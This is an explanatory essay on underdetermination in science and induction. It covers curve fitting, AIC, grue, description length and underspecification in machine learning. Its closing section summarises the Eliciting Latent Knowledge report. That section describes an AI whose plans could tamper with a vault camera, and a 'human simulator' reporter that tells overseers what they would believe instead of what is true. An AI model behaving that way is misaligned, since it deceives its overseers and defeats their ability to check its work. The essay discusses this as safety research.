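# Underdetermination: why evidence and consistency leave more than one world-view standing

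## What it means for evidence to leave a question open

Underdetermination occurs when the available evidence does not single out one theory or set of beliefs. Most of the literature on it comes from the philosophy of science, but it turns up wherever people reason from limited information. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* introduces it with the example of someone who spends exactly $10 on apples that cost $1 each and oranges that cost $2 each. This information does not determine how many of each they bought.

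If a bag with only one kind of fruit counts, there are six possibilities:

| Oranges | Apples | Pieces of fruit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 1 | 8 | 9 |
| 2 | 6 | 8 |
| 3 | 4 | 7 |
| 4 | 2 | 6 |
| 5 | 0 | 5 |

The $10 total is evidence because it rules out some combinations, such as six oranges, or two oranges with seven apples. But it still leaves more than one combination possible.

Further facts can shorten the list. Suppose a neighbour saw at least one fruit of each kind in the bag. That rules out the all-apple and all-orange baskets and leaves four. If the neighbour also noticed more oranges than apples, only the basket with four oranges and two apples fits. The total number of fruit would have been enough by itself to identify the basket, since no two baskets hold the same number. But some true facts don't help. The number of apples is even in all six baskets, so learning that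 it was even rules none of them out. New evidence shortens the list only when it fits some of the remaining candidates and not others.

Underdetermination is also why correlation does not imply causation. Suppose researchers find that children who play more violent video games behave more aggressively in the playground. The games may cause the aggression, aggressive children may seek out such games, or something else, such as bullying, may produce both. Each explanation predicts the correlation, so even a strong correlation is not enough to tell which is right. Surveying ten times as many children would measure the correlation more precisely, but all three explanations would still fit. An experiment that assigned games to children at random might distinguish between them.

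### Some terms

A few words recur in every case, and they have narrower meanings here than in ordinary speech.

- A *theory* is a claim, or a set of claims, that goes beyond what anyone has observed. Example: "The bag holds three oranges and four apples", from someone who has not looked inside.
- *Evidence* is what people have observed that bears on the theory. Example: the receipt for $10.
- An *auxiliary assumption* is a background belief needed to draw a testable prediction from a theory. Example: the shopkeeper charged the marked prices.
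- A *consistency constraint* is a rule that forbids certain combinations of true and false. Example: "the bag holds an orange" and "the bag holds no orange" cannot both be true.
- A *world-view* is an assignment of true or false to every statement under consideration that breaks none of the stated constraints. Example: if those two statements about the orange are the only ones under consideration, calling one true and the other false is a world-view, and calling both true is not.

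A world-view in this sense can consist of as few as two statements about an orange, and it has nothing to do with anyone's outlook on life.

### Which belief to drop, and which theory to pick

Suppose a friend of the shopper believes that the bag holds three oranges and four apples, and wants to test this without opening it. She assumes that an apple weighs 150 grams and an orange 200, so the fruit should weigh 1,200 grams. She puts the bag on a kitchen scale, and it shows 1,400. At least one of her beliefs is false. Her theory about what is in the bag may be wrong, since one orange and eight apples would weigh exactly 1,400 grams. But the scale may read 200 grams too high, or the oranges may be unusually large, and in either case she can keep the theory.

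In *holist underdetermination*, a failed prediction shows that some assumption is wrong but not which one. The name comes from holism, here the view that people can test a belief only together with other beliefs.

In *contrastive underdetermination*, the same evidence supports two or more incompatible theories, as a $10 receipt supports six baskets. This can arise without a failed prediction. The holist problem is how to revise a set of beliefs one already holds, whereas the contrastive problem is which theory to accept given the evidence.

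Either problem can be solved without solving the other. Someone who knew that only one theory fitted the evidence so far might still not know what to give up if a prediction failed tomorrow. And someone who knew exactly which assumption to blame for a failure might still find a dozen replacements for it that fit equally well. But the philosopher Martin Carrier points out in *Underdetermination as an Epistemological Test Tube* that there is a logical link between the problems, which runs in one direction. If the friend can either blame the scale or change her mind about the fruit, then two incompatible sets of beliefs fit the reading, which is the contrastive problem. But the fact that two sets of beliefs fit the evidence does not show that she could hold on to any particular belief she likes.

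Underdetermination is *transient* if further evidence could decide between the rivals, and *permanent* if no obtainable evidence could. This use of "transient" comes from the philosopher Larry Sklar; Carrier speaks of "temporary indistinguishability" and "in-principle equivalence". The unopened bag is a transient case, and so was the long dispute in physics over whether light consists of particles or waves. Both theories accounted for the whole of geometric optics, the rules by which rays travel, reflect and bend, but they gave different explanations of why light bends when it enters water. The particle theory implied that light speeds up there and the wave theory that it slows down. In the mid-nineteenth century, the physicist Léon Foucault found that it slows down.

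René Descartes imagined an all-powerful demon that gives him every experience he would have had in a real world of rocks and trees. This is an extreme case of evidence permanently leaving a question open, because no observation could expose the demon. But it is a reason to doubt everything, so it poses no special difficulty for scientists.

More ordinary permanent cases arise when evidence has been lost. If the shopper has eaten the fruit and nobody counted it, all six baskets may remain possible forever, although looking in the bag that day would have settled the question. Geologists, paleontologists and archaeologists routinely deal with such losses. Philosophers disagree about whether this makes underdetermination a worse problem for these fields than for the experimental sciences.

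The surviving candidates need not be equally believable. All six baskets fit the receipt, but a shopper who went out for apple pie ingredients probably did not come home with five oranges. Larry Laudan, a philosopher of science and a well-known critic of grand claims about underdetermination, argued in 1990 that defenders of such claims blur this point. He said they show that several responses to the evidence are logically possible, then draw conclusions that would follow only if all those responses were equally reasonable.

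### Mill, Duhem and Quine

John Stuart Mill set out the contrastive problem in *A System of Logic* in 1843. His target was the wave theory of light, which then required an ether, an undetected medium that filled space and carried the waves. Mill refused to call such a hypothesis probably true merely because it accounted for all the known phenomena. He wrote that two conflicting hypotheses can sometimes both do that tolerably well, and that there are probably "many others" that human minds are not equipped to think of. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inductive science* quotes this wording from the first edition; in a later edition, Mill changed "many others" to "a thousand more".

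William Whewell, a historian and philosopher of science, answered that he knew of no such case where the phenomena were numerous and complicated. Mill reasonably replied that Whewell himself had argued that people could nearly always have modified discarded theories to fit the facts. One of Whewell's examples was Descartes's theory that whirlpools of matter carry the planets around.

The holist problem is due to Pierre Duhem, a French physicist and historian of science. In *Physical Theory and Experiment*, a chapter of his 1906 book *The Aim and Structure of Physical Theory*, he argued that a physicist never tests a hypothesis alone, so a failed prediction shows that something is wrong but not which assumption is at fault. He also saw the contrastive problem, remarking that a physicist can never be sure of having thought of every possible hypothesis. But he meant these points to apply to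 physics, and he thought testing in physiology was logically much simpler. A physiologist who believes that a certain nerve root controls movement can cut it and see whether the animal still moves. Even there, Duhem conceded that a physiologist who reads a thermometer or a galvanometer is trusting the physics behind the instrument.

The American philosopher W. V. O. Quine removed the restriction. In *Two Dogmas of Empiricism*, Quine (1951) argued that all our beliefs, from "the most casual matters of geography and history" to atomic physics, mathematics and logic, are tested against experience together. He also strengthened the claim. Duhem had held that a failed prediction can be accommodated in more than one way, whereas Quine held that one can keep any statement at all if one changes enough of the others.

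The common name "Duhem-Quine thesis" is a little odd historically. Quine did not mention Duhem in his 1951 article and credited him only in a footnote to the later version, as a web edition of *Two Dogmas of Empiricism* that marks the differences between the two shows. Neither man carefully separated the holist problem from the contrastive one. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Underdetermination of Scientific Theory*, Quine never gave an independent argument for the contrastive kind and simply asserted that there are surely alternatives. Anyone who does not share his view that all beliefs face experience together therefore needs some other reason to take the contrastive problem seriously.

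### Consistent is not the same as true

When the evidence runs out, it is tempting to ask which of the remaining answers hang together. How much can that settle? Take the $10 bill and the marked prices as given, and consider these statements about the bag:

1. It holds at least one orange.
2. It holds ten apples.
3. It holds fewer than ten pieces of fruit.

Each of the three statements is either true or false, which gives eight possible combinations, and the arithmetic rules out six. Ten apples use up all the money, so statements 1 and 2 cannot both be true. They cannot both be false either, because without an orange the whole $10 must have been spent on apples. Since every orange takes the place of two apples, statement 3 is true exactly when statement 1 is.

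That leaves two world-views. In the first, the bag holds at least one orange, does not hold ten apples, and holds fewer than ten pieces. In the second, it holds ten apples, no orange, and ten pieces in all. If the bag really holds three oranges and four apples, the second world-view is wrong about all three statements, even though it contains no contradiction.

A correct constraint rules out only combinations that cannot occur, so it never rules out the true assignment, which describes what is actually in the bag. Any assignment that breaks a correct constraint therefore contains at least one error. But any number of false assignments may also be consistent with all the constraints.

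The word "correct" matters in that argument. Suppose the shopkeeper had quietly cut the price of oranges to $1, and the shopper came home with three oranges and seven apples. Statement 1 is then true and statement 3 is false, a combination the arithmetic ruled out. Anyone who applied that rule would reject the true description and keep a false one, because the rule depended on an auxiliary assumption about prices. The rule that a statement and its negation cannot both be true is far safer, although Quine thought that even the laws of logic were in principle open to revision.

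The philosopher Bertrand Russell points out in *The Analysis of Mind* that a novel can be consistent throughout and still be partly or wholly false. He writes that a consistent fairy-tale, however elaborate, is "a different thing from truth".

Some philosophers have resisted this by redefining truth. On the coherence theory, a belief's truth consists in its coherence with the right body of beliefs. Beliefs usually count as coherent when they support one another and don't contradict one another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Coherence Theory of Truth* summarizes Brand Blanshard's 1939 argument for the theory. He reasoned that if truth consisted in matching objective facts, coherence could not be a test of truth, since nothing guarantees that even a perfectly coherent set of beliefs matches the facts. He held that coherence is a test of truth, and concluded that truth must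 consist in something other than matching the facts.

Blanshard's argument works only if a test has to be infallible, and most tests are not. A smoke alarm that sometimes goes off for burnt toast is still a test for fire. Coherence can likewise be some evidence of truth without guaranteeing it. If it is, the argument gives no reason to stop thinking of truth as a match with the facts.

Consistent errors occur in ordinary judgments as well as in philosophers' invented cases. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, asked five people to look at pairs of blog posts, one by a man and one by a woman, and judge which was more likely the man's. The only constraint was that they could not rank post A above post B and also B above A. Their judgments always met this constraint but were right about 60% of the time, compared with about 50% for tossing a coin.

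This matters for AI because people cannot reliably check the answers of a system that is better than they are at a task. Some methods, including one by Wen and colleagues, therefore choose for a language model (an AI system trained to predict text) whichever set of answers fits together best. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) used deliberately awkward data to test a range of methods that do without human answers to the questions at hand, and found that none performed reliably well.

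## Many curves through the same points

A shopper's $10 left six possible baskets, and one or two further facts were enough to pick one. With measurements, the list of possibilities can be infinite. Suppose someone measures a quantity y at three values of x and gets the points (0, 0), (1, 1) and (2, 2). The straight line y = x passes through all three. So does every curve of the form

y = x + c·x(x − 1)(x − 2)

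where c is any number at all. At x = 0, 1 and 2, one of the factors in the added term is zero, so the term vanishes and the curve meets the line. Everywhere else the curves disagree:

| c | y at x = 1 | y at x = 1.5 | y at x = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 1 | 1.875 | −3 |
| 0 (the line) | 1 | 1.5 | 3 |
| 1 | 1 | 1.125 | 9 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 27 |

At x = 3 the product x(x − 1)(x − 2) equals 6, so the curve gives y = 3 + 6c, and the choice of c can produce any prediction. For example, c = 97/6 gives y = 100, and that curve fits the three measurements as well as the line does.

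Suppose that a measurement at x = 3 gives y = 3. This rules out every curve in the family except the one with c = 0, so it eliminates infinitely many curves. But the curves y = x + c·x(x − 1)(x − 2)(x − 3) pass through all four points for every c, and at x = 4 they give 4 + 24c. If the fourth measurement had been 9, only the cubic with c = 1 would have remained from the original family, and infinitely many other curves would still have passed through all four points.

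This works for any number of points. If n points have different x-values, exactly one polynomial of degree n − 1 or less passes through them. Call it P(x). A formula usually credited to Joseph-Louis Lagrange builds it from one term per point. Each term is zero at all the other points and has the right height at its own. For the three points here, the terms are 0, −x(x − 2) and x(x − 1), which add up to x. Every polynomial through the n points then has the form

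y = P(x) + q(x)·(x − x₁)(x − x₂)…(x − xₙ)

where q(x) is any polynomial. The reason is that the difference between two polynomials that agree at x₁, …, xₙ is zero at each of those values, so it must contain each of the factors. To reach a chosen value v at some new x, it is enough to make q the constant (v − P(x)) ÷ [(x − x₁)…(x − xₙ)], and the divisor cannot be zero because x is not one of the values already measured.

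A measurement at almost any new x will tell two particular curves apart, so the underdetermination between them is transient. But infinitely many curves still fit the data after each new measurement. Measuring again at 0, 1 and 2, however often or precisely, would not separate any of the curves in the table.

### Preferring the simpler curve

The usual reply is that people should prefer simpler curves, and most would readily draw the straight line here. It is harder to explain why simpler curves should be more likely to be true. What counts as simple also depends on the language used to describe the curves.

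In 1929 the astronomer Edwin Hubble proposed that the speed at which distant galaxies recede is proportional to their distance, though he could in principle have fitted a tenth-degree polynomial instead. The philosopher John Norton points out in *The Material Theory of Induction* that new data would probably expose a wrong line much sooner than a wrong polynomial, because the polynomial can be adjusted to fit the new data. This is a good reason to try the line first, even if it is no more likely to be true.

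Norton argues that when simplicity does point to the truth, it is standing in for facts that people already know. When people see one line of footprints on a beach, they conclude that a single bird left them, which is a simpler explanation than two one-legged birds hopping in step. When the beach is covered in tracks, they conclude that a flock landed, even though one very busy bird would be simpler. In both cases they rely on what they know about birds.

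The same goes for the three points. The line is a good guess if x is time in hours and y is the distance covered by someone walking at a steady pace, but a very bad one if y is the height of the tide in metres, because the tide would then be 12 metres high after twelve hours.

### What Akaike's criterion estimates

Real measurements contain errors, so even the true curve will usually miss some of the points. Norton gives the example of a bus that arrives at 11:58, 12:04 and 12:02 on successive days. The hypothesis that it cycles through exactly those three times fits perfectly. The hypothesis that it arrives around 12:00 fits less well but better predicts when it will come the next day. Statisticians say the first hypothesis is overfitted because it fits the random errors as well as the pattern.

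In the 1970s the Japanese statistician Hirotugu Akaike worked out how much overfitting to expect. He gave each family of curves, such as all straight lines or all cubics, a score, and the family with the lowest score is the one to use:

AIC = 2k − 2 ln L

Here k is the number of adjustable parameters, which is two for lines and four for cubics. L is the probability that the family's best-fitting member gives to the data, and ln is the natural logarithm. Forster and Sober brought this result to philosophers in *How to Tell When Simpler, More Unified, or Less Ad Hoc Theories Will Provide More Accurate Predictions* (1994). On the traditional view, the data give no evidence about what form a curve should take, so prior probabilities, simplicity or a background theory must settle it. Forster and Sober replied that the data can support a conclusion about the form, because they can be used to estimate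 how accurately each family will predict.

*Instrumentalism, Parsimony, and the Akaike Framework* (Sober 2002) defines a family's predictive accuracy as its average success when we repeatedly fit it to old data and use the best-fitting member to predict new data from the same source. Success is measured by the logarithm of the probability that this member gives to the new data. Akaike proved that ln L − k is an unbiased estimate of predictive accuracy, meaning that it is neither too high nor too low on average. Multiplying it by −2 gives the AIC.

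On the data used for fitting, the best-fitting curve does better than the true one by an average of half a unit of log-probability per parameter, because it has partly fitted the errors. On new data it does worse than the true curve by the same average amount. So ln L overstates how well the family will do on new data by an average of one unit per parameter, and subtracting k, the number of parameters, corrects for this.

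If the errors follow a bell curve with a known standard deviation, −2 ln L is, up to a constant, the sum of the squared misses divided by the square of that standard deviation. A cubic has two more parameters than a line, so it must reduce this quantity by more than 4 to get the lower score. If twenty measurements all lie exactly on y = x, no cubic can reduce it, so the line's score is lower by 4. In Norton's coin example, if 100 tosses give between 43 and 57 heads, the hypothesis that the coin is fair scores better than the family that sets the chance of heads to whatever fits best. Outside that range, the family's better fit outweighs the penalty for its extra parameter.

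This justifies preferring simpler families for prediction, but a false family can predict better than a true one. Sober's example is the average height of corn plants in two large populations. Samples from them average 62 and 64 inches. The hypothesis that the population averages are equal is almost certainly false, because two large populations are very unlikely to match exactly. Its best-fitting version puts both at 63 inches, and this may still predict the next samples better than 62 and 64 do, because much of the two-inch gap may be due to chance.

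The method also depends on which families people choose to compare. For example, the single curve y = x + 100·x(x − 1)(x − 2) can be treated as a family with one member. It has no adjustable parameters and hits all three points, so its score is 4 lower than that of the straight lines. This is cheating, because someone built the curve from the points, but the score doesn't reflect that. Norton objects more generally that anyone can lower k by fixing a parameter in advance at its best-fitting value.

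### Beyond the sampled range

Akaike's proof assumes that new data come from the same underlying curve as the old data, and that the new x-values come from the same distribution as the old ones. Sober stresses that these are empirical assumptions about the problem at hand, so the case for simplicity depends on whether they hold. Because of the assumption about x-values, the argument does not extend beyond the sampled range.

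In *Model Selection, Simplicity, and Scientific Inference*, Myrvold and Harper (2002) fitted sums of sine and cosine waves to 100 measurements scattered around the bell-shaped curve y = 10e^(−x²), at x-values between −1 and 1. A constant and four waves tended to give a good fit, and adding more led to overfitting. But all of these waves repeat every two units. At x = 2, outside the range of the data, the fitted curve must therefore return to its height at x = 0, about 10, whereas the true curve has dropped to about 0.2.

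Curves that fit the same data can also disagree between the observed points. Under Kepler's harmonic law, the length of a planet's year is proportional to its distance from the sun raised to the power 3/2. Myrvold and Harper found a fourth-degree polynomial that closely fits the six planets Kepler knew. If all future data came from those six planets, the polynomial would predict them better than Kepler's law, but it would clearly be less reliable for a planet at a distance between theirs.

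Myrvold and Harper draw on Newton to explain why we should trust Kepler's law at distances where there was no planet to observe. Newton showed that the power 3/2 holds if and only if the planets' accelerations towards the sun fall off with the square of the distance. Each planet then provides its own measurement of the sun's pull. Scaled to seven times the Earth–sun distance, the six measurements lie between 0.8055 and 0.8120 Earth–sun distances per year squared. The polynomial's coefficients do not measure anything physical, so there is no similar reason to expect the polynomial to hold at other distances. This argument for Kepler's law is a good reason to extrapolate it, but the argument comes from a theory of motion and could not have come from the AIC.

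Without such a theory, the obvious next step is to test the rivals under new conditions. The psychologists Busemeyer and Wang (2000) formalized this in *Model Comparisons and Model Selections Based on Generalization Criterion Methodology*. Their method estimates each rival's parameters under one set of conditions, then compares the rivals' predictions under different conditions. With the three points, that means looking at x = 3. They contrast this with the more common practice of splitting one sample at random, fitting the rivals to one part and testing them on the other. Both parts come from the same conditions, so that test cannot separate rivals whose predictions differ only under other conditions.

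### Equally accurate predictors

Machine learning developers normally fit a program with millions of adjustable numbers to a set of examples and then check it on examples they held back. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls a training procedure underspecified if it can return many predictors that do equally well on this check, and shows how differently such predictors can behave elsewhere.

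In one experiment, researchers trained 50 image classifiers of the same standard design on the same photographs. They changed only the random seed, a number that determines chance details of training such as the starting values. They tested all 50 on ordinary photographs, on heavily corrupted versions of them, and on ObjectNet, a collection that shows familiar objects in unusual settings.

| Test images | Average accuracy | Standard deviation across the 50 |
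|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 75.9% | 0.1 points |
| Brightness changed | 60.7% | 0.3 points |
| Pixelated | 19.7% | 2.4 points |
| Motion blur | 10.0% | 0.7 points |
| Contrast changed | 9.1% | 0.8 points |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% | 0.2 points |

The classifiers were nearly equally accurate on ordinary photographs, but their accuracy varied more than twenty times as much on pixelated ones. A classifier's score on the ordinary photographs did not reliably indicate how it would do on the corrupted ones, so picking the best scorer would have helped little. On ObjectNet, two classifiers disagreed on 51% of the images on average, compared with 25% for ordinary images of the same kinds of object.

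The collapse in average accuracy is a separate problem from the spread. All 50 classifiers were bad at pixelated images. Sometimes training data give every predictor the same flaw. For example, doctors had drawn ink marks around skin lesions they judged cancerous, and a program trained on the pictures came to rely on the ink. Identically trained predictors should share such a flaw. When they differ, the training data did not fully determine how they would behave, and chance produced the differences. These systems are now old, but D'Amour and colleagues found similar spreads in programs for reading medical images, processing language and predicting clinical risk. The accuracy of a larger image classifier, which was better on every test, still varied by 1.9 points between identically trained copies when the contrast changed, and by only 0.1 on ordinary photographs.

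A Rashomon set is the set of predictors in a given class whose accuracy is close to the best achievable. The name comes from Akira Kurosawa's 1950 film, in which witnesses give incompatible accounts of the same killing. A related term, predictive multiplicity, refers to disagreement among such predictors about individual cases. Two programs that are each right about 90 loan applicants out of 100 can disagree about as many as 20 of them, and the decisions for those 20 then depend on which program the bank uses.

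### Theories are not curves

A sceptic might accept all this but object that scientific theories are not curves. Norton makes a version of this objection to Forster and Sober, who applied Akaike's lesson to the choice between Ptolemy's Earth-centred astronomy and Copernicus's sun-centred one. The AIC corrects for random error in data, and Norton thinks random error was not essential to that choice.

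Curves also make rivals look too easy to produce. The formula above generates as many as anyone wants, but no formula generates alternatives to plate tectonics. Laudan's point about equally reasonable responses also applies here. In *Underdetermination and Theoretical Virtues*, the philosopher Dana Tulodziecki notes that a sufficiently elaborate hoax story is compatible with the evidence for the moon landing without being a serious rival. The objection is right that the existence of endless curves does not show that scientists usually face several credible theories.

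But many scientific theories do contain unknown quantities that scientists have to estimate from data, and there the analogy is close. D'Amour and colleagues use the simplest standard model of an epidemic, which has two unknowns: the transmission rate β and the average number of days D for which a person is infectious. Early on, when almost everyone can still catch the disease, infections grow exponentially at the rate β − 1/D, and case counts determine only that difference. If people are infectious for ten days and β is 0.3 per day, growth is 0.2 per day. If they are infectious for two days and β is 0.7, growth is also 0.2 per day. The early case counts are the same, but the predicted peak is about 30% of the population infected at once in the first case and under 5% in the second.

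These rivals are two ordinary claims about a disease rather than contrived formulas, and a health service would want to know which is true. Epidemiologists who advise governments narrow down the answer with other evidence, such as studies of how the virus behaves in patients, which bear on D, and data on how often people meet, which bear on β.

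## Green, grue and labels that agree on every checked case

The preference for a straight line through three points depends on describing the points in terms of x and y. If we use x and z = y − x(x − 1)(x − 2) instead, the cubic with c = 1 becomes the straight line z = x, and the old straight line becomes a cubic. In London lectures in 1953, the American philosopher Nelson Goodman showed that the same thing can happen with ordinary words. His example, in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (Goodman 1983), is the colour of emeralds.

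Take some future time t, say the end of 2030, and suppose that every emerald anyone has examined so far is green. Goodman invented the word "grue". A thing is grue if someone examines it before t and it is green, or if nobody examines it before t and it is blue. An emerald that a jeweller examined last week and found to be green is therefore also grue, and so is every other emerald that anyone has examined. This gives two hypotheses:

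- All emeralds are green.
- All emeralds are grue.

Every emerald examined so far is an instance of both the green hypothesis and the grue hypothesis. If a hypothesis gains support simply from its instances, the two are equally supported. But an emerald first found in 2031 should be green under the green hypothesis and blue under the grue hypothesis. The grue hypothesis implies that emeralds not found before t have been blue all along, not that any stone will change colour.

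Observing one emerald in 2031 would decide between "green" and this version of "grue", but a version with a later date would still fit every observation, just as many curves pass through any finite set of points.

Goodman accepted that we should expect emeralds to be green, and asked what makes the green hypothesis better than the grue one. David Hume had traced predictions to habits that past regularities create, and Goodman replied that this does not help unless we can say which regularities count. "Regularities are where you find them, and you can find them anywhere," he wrote. For example, every word his audience had heard so far had come before the last sentence of his lecture, but nobody concluded from this that the last sentence would never come.

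### Why the date in the definition does not help

It is tempting to object that "grue" has a date in its definition and "green" does not. Goodman answered with a second word, "bleen", for things that someone examines before t and that are blue, or that nobody examines before t and that are green. The four cases are:

| | Someone examines it before t | Nobody examines it before t |
|---|---|---|
| The thing is green | grue | bleen |
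| The thing is blue | bleen | grue |

Read the other way, the table defines green and blue in terms of grue and bleen. A thing is green if someone examines it before t and it is grue, or if nobody does and it is bleen. It is blue if someone examines it before t and it is bleen, or if nobody does and it is grue. For someone who grew up with "grue" and "bleen", "green" is the odd word, because its definition mentions a time. Whether a definition mentions a time depends on which words the speaker starts with.

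Green and grue may still be asymmetric, because an English speaker can see that a stone is green by looking at it, whereas a grue speaker seems to need to know when someone first examined it. That might make "grue" hard to learn, but it doesn't settle what colour the next emerald will be.

### What might favour green

Goodman's own answer appealed to the history of the words. People have used "green" to make predictions many times and have almost never used "grue", so "green" is much better *entrenched*. His rule covers hypotheses that have some confirmed cases, no counterexamples and some cases still to check. Before t, both emerald hypotheses qualify. When two such hypotheses conflict, the one with the much better entrenched word overrides the other.

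Every prediction that succeeded with "green" before t would also have succeeded with "grue". "Green" has the better record only because people used it, and "grue" would have the better record if they had grown up with that word instead. Goodman accepted something close to this, writing that "the roots of inductive validity are to be found in our use of language". He thought that rules of induction, like rules of deduction, are justified if they fit the practice that people accept on reflection, and that it is a mistake to demand a further guarantee. His position is coherent, but it offers little more than a fact about vocabulary as a reason to expect the next emerald to be green.

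Quine looked for the answer in biology. People see green things as similar to one another, but not grue things. He calls this sense of similarity an animal endowment, presumably produced by natural selection, that people later refine into the standards of theoretical science (quoted in the blog post *Evolution Quotes*, 2012). But natural selection has acted only in the past. If t is the end of 2030, an ancestor who expected grue leaves would have looked for food in the same places as one who expected green leaves, and had as many children. It is hard to see how an animal could have evolved a sensitivity to a date in 2030. This explains why people think in terms of green, but not why stones should turn out to be green rather than grue.

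The scientific stage of Quine's account is more convincing. Small amounts of chromium make emeralds green, and no known process makes a stone's chemistry depend on when somebody digs it up. But chemists learned this by extending words such as "chromium" from tested samples to untested ones, and each of those words has a grue-like counterpart that fits the tested samples equally well.

The philosopher David Lewis tried to find a reason to prefer "green" to "grue" that doesn't depend on people. In *New Work for a Theory of Universals* (1983), he distinguished natural properties from the rest. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Natural/Non-Natural Distinction*, he needed the distinction because he believed that any set of actual and possible objects has a matching property, the property of belonging to that set. Grue things therefore share a property just as green things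 do. But according to *Lewis on Reference and Eligibility*, Lewis held that a few properties are perfectly natural, and that others are more natural the shorter their definitions in terms of those few. A definition of "grue" in those terms would presumably have to define both green and blue and include a date, so it would be longer than a definition of "green".

If Lewis is right, the world itself determines the vocabulary for measuring simplicity, but we still have to find out what that vocabulary is. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Properties*, Lewis gave the methods of physics a central role in identifying the perfectly natural properties, and nobody should hope to list them before physicists have a final theory. But everything physicists have measured also fits a theory that replaces electric charge with a grue-like version of charge. To reject that theory,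 they must already prefer properties like green to properties like grue, and the list was supposed to justify that preference.

In 1975, Frank Jackson focused on the sample instead of the word. Someone who has seen only cooked lobsters has seen only red ones, but should not expect lobsters in the sea to be red, because the cooked ones would not have been red if nobody had cooked them. Jackson argued that people may extend a property from examined things to unexamined ones only if the examined things would have had it even if nobody had examined them. An emerald that has been examined would still have been green if nobody had examined it, but it would not have been grue, because an unexamined green stone is bleen.

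The obvious retort is that a believer in grue will deny this, and say that the emerald would have been blue if nobody had examined it. Warren (2021), in *Gruesome Counterfactuals*, defends Jackson against two versions of the retort:

- Adina Roskies argued that any claim to know that the emerald would still have been green begs the question. Warren answers that the dispute is no longer about words. Goodman's definitions of "green" and "grue" are common ground, but a person who thinks that the stone would have been blue thinks that the colour of stones depends on whether anyone looks at them. There are good scientific reasons to reject that, and they do not rely on any rule about "grue".
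- Christopher Dorst imagined someone who accepts the same facts but judges similarity differently. On the standard account, a claim about what would have happened is true if it holds in the imaginary situations most similar to the real one. A grue speaker may think that a situation in which the emerald is unexamined and blue is the more similar. Warren answers that this person no longer means the same thing by "would", so the disagreement is merely verbal.

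Warren's answer to Roskies seems right if we can take science for granted, though he accepts that this background knowledge eventually needs explaining too. His answer to Dorst is weaker, because if the two people expect different colours in 2031, they disagree about more than words.

### The shortest description

Many people would still like to say that the green hypothesis is just simpler, and there is a precise way to try. Write each hypothesis as a computer program and prefer the shortest. This looks objective because of a theorem that Ray Solomonoff and Andrey Kolmogorov proved independently in the 1960s. Let K_A(h) be the length in bits of the shortest description of h in a general-purpose programming language A, and K_B(h) its length in another such language B. Then there is a constant C, the same for every h, such that

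|K_A(h) − K_B(h)| ≤ C

The proof relies on the fact that a programmer can write an interpreter for language B in language A. Any description in B, with this interpreter in front of it, is a description in A, so the shortest description in A is longer than the shortest in B by at most the length of the interpreter. The same argument works in the other direction, and C is the length of the longer interpreter.

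But C can determine which hypothesis gets more weight. Suppose "all emeralds are green" takes 10 bits and "all emeralds are grue" takes 60 in English, which has a built-in word for green, and the lengths are reversed in a language with a built-in word for grue. A common prior halves a hypothesis's weight for each extra bit. An English speaker then gives green 2^50 (about 10^15) times the weight of grue, and a speaker of the other language does the reverse. Emeralds observed before t fit both hypotheses, so observing ten million of them changes neither speaker's ratio.

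After t, the data can favor one hypothesis over the other. Suppose that the grue speaker sees green emeralds and needs 20 bits to record each one as an exception. With three exceptions, the grue hypothesis takes 10 + 60 = 70 bits, while "all emeralds are green" takes 60 bits in the same language, so the grue speaker should switch. The constant stops mattering given enough evidence that separates the hypotheses, but a finite amount may not be enough, and evidence that fits both never is.

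The constant can also be as large as anyone likes. Starting from any language, we can give a favourite hypothesis the one-bit code "1" and put a "0" in front of every old description. The favourite then has the shortest description, and everything else is only one bit longer than before. Calling such a language contrived requires measuring how complicated it is, which depends on the language used to describe it.

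It is sensible to fix the language for describing rules before seeing the data. There are fewer than 2^20 descriptions shorter than 20 bits. If 40 labels came from coin tosses, the chance that any of these descriptions reproduces all 40 is less than 2^20 ÷ 2^40, or about one in a million. A short rule that fits 40 real labels is therefore very good evidence of some pattern in those 40, but it is not enough to show that the pattern continues.

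### 2^60 ways to be right so far

Suppose a dataset has 100 statements, each true or false, and people have checked 40 of them. Each check rules out half of the remaining labelings, so of the 2^100 possible at the start, 2^60 (about 10^18) agree with all 40 answers. Each unchecked statement is labeled true in exactly half of these, so someone who gave all the labelings equal weight would learn nothing about the other 60 statements from the 40 answers. Logical connections between the statements would reduce the number of possible labelings, though often not to one.

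How people choose what to check matters here, as it did for Jackson. Suppose someone proposes a labeling in advance, it is wrong about 20 of the 100 statements, and people then check 40 at random. The chance that they find none of the 20 errors is about 1 in 128,000, so a labeling that passes such a test is probably mostly right. But if people can check only the 40 easiest statements, and the errors are all among the other 60, the labeling will pass however many of the easy statements they check.

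### Reporting what is true or what a person would think

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the nonprofit Alignment Research Center, describes an AI system in this position that guards a diamond in a vault. One part of the system, the predictor, predicts what the vault's camera would show if a given plan were carried out. The system then carries out a plan whose predicted video people like. Some plans are too complicated for people to follow, and one of these might swap the diamond for a fake or tamper with the camera.

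If the predictor correctly forecasts a reassuring video because a thief will rig the camera, something in its internal computation must reflect the rigging. Christiano and colleagues therefore add a second part, the reporter, which reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" People train it on cases where they are sure of the answer and hope that it will also answer honestly in the others. Two very different reporters would do perfectly in this training. A *direct translator* puts the predictor's internal information about the diamond into human terms. A *human simulator* gives the answer a person would reach from the video and actions.

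| What happens | Direct translator: is the diamond there? | Human simulator: is the diamond there? |
|---|---|---|
| The diamond stays, and people can tell | Yes | Yes |
| A thief takes it in plain view | No | No |
| A thief takes it and the camera shows a perfect fake | No | Yes |

Only the first two rows can appear in the training data, because labelers would get the third wrong.

Like grue, the human simulator matches the truth on every case people have checked and departs from it elsewhere. But it is harder to dismiss, because grue is a contrived concept, while "what a person would conclude" is an ordinary one that also describes how the labels were produced. If the people labeling the data make even one mistake, the simulator will copy it and fit the labels better than the translator does.

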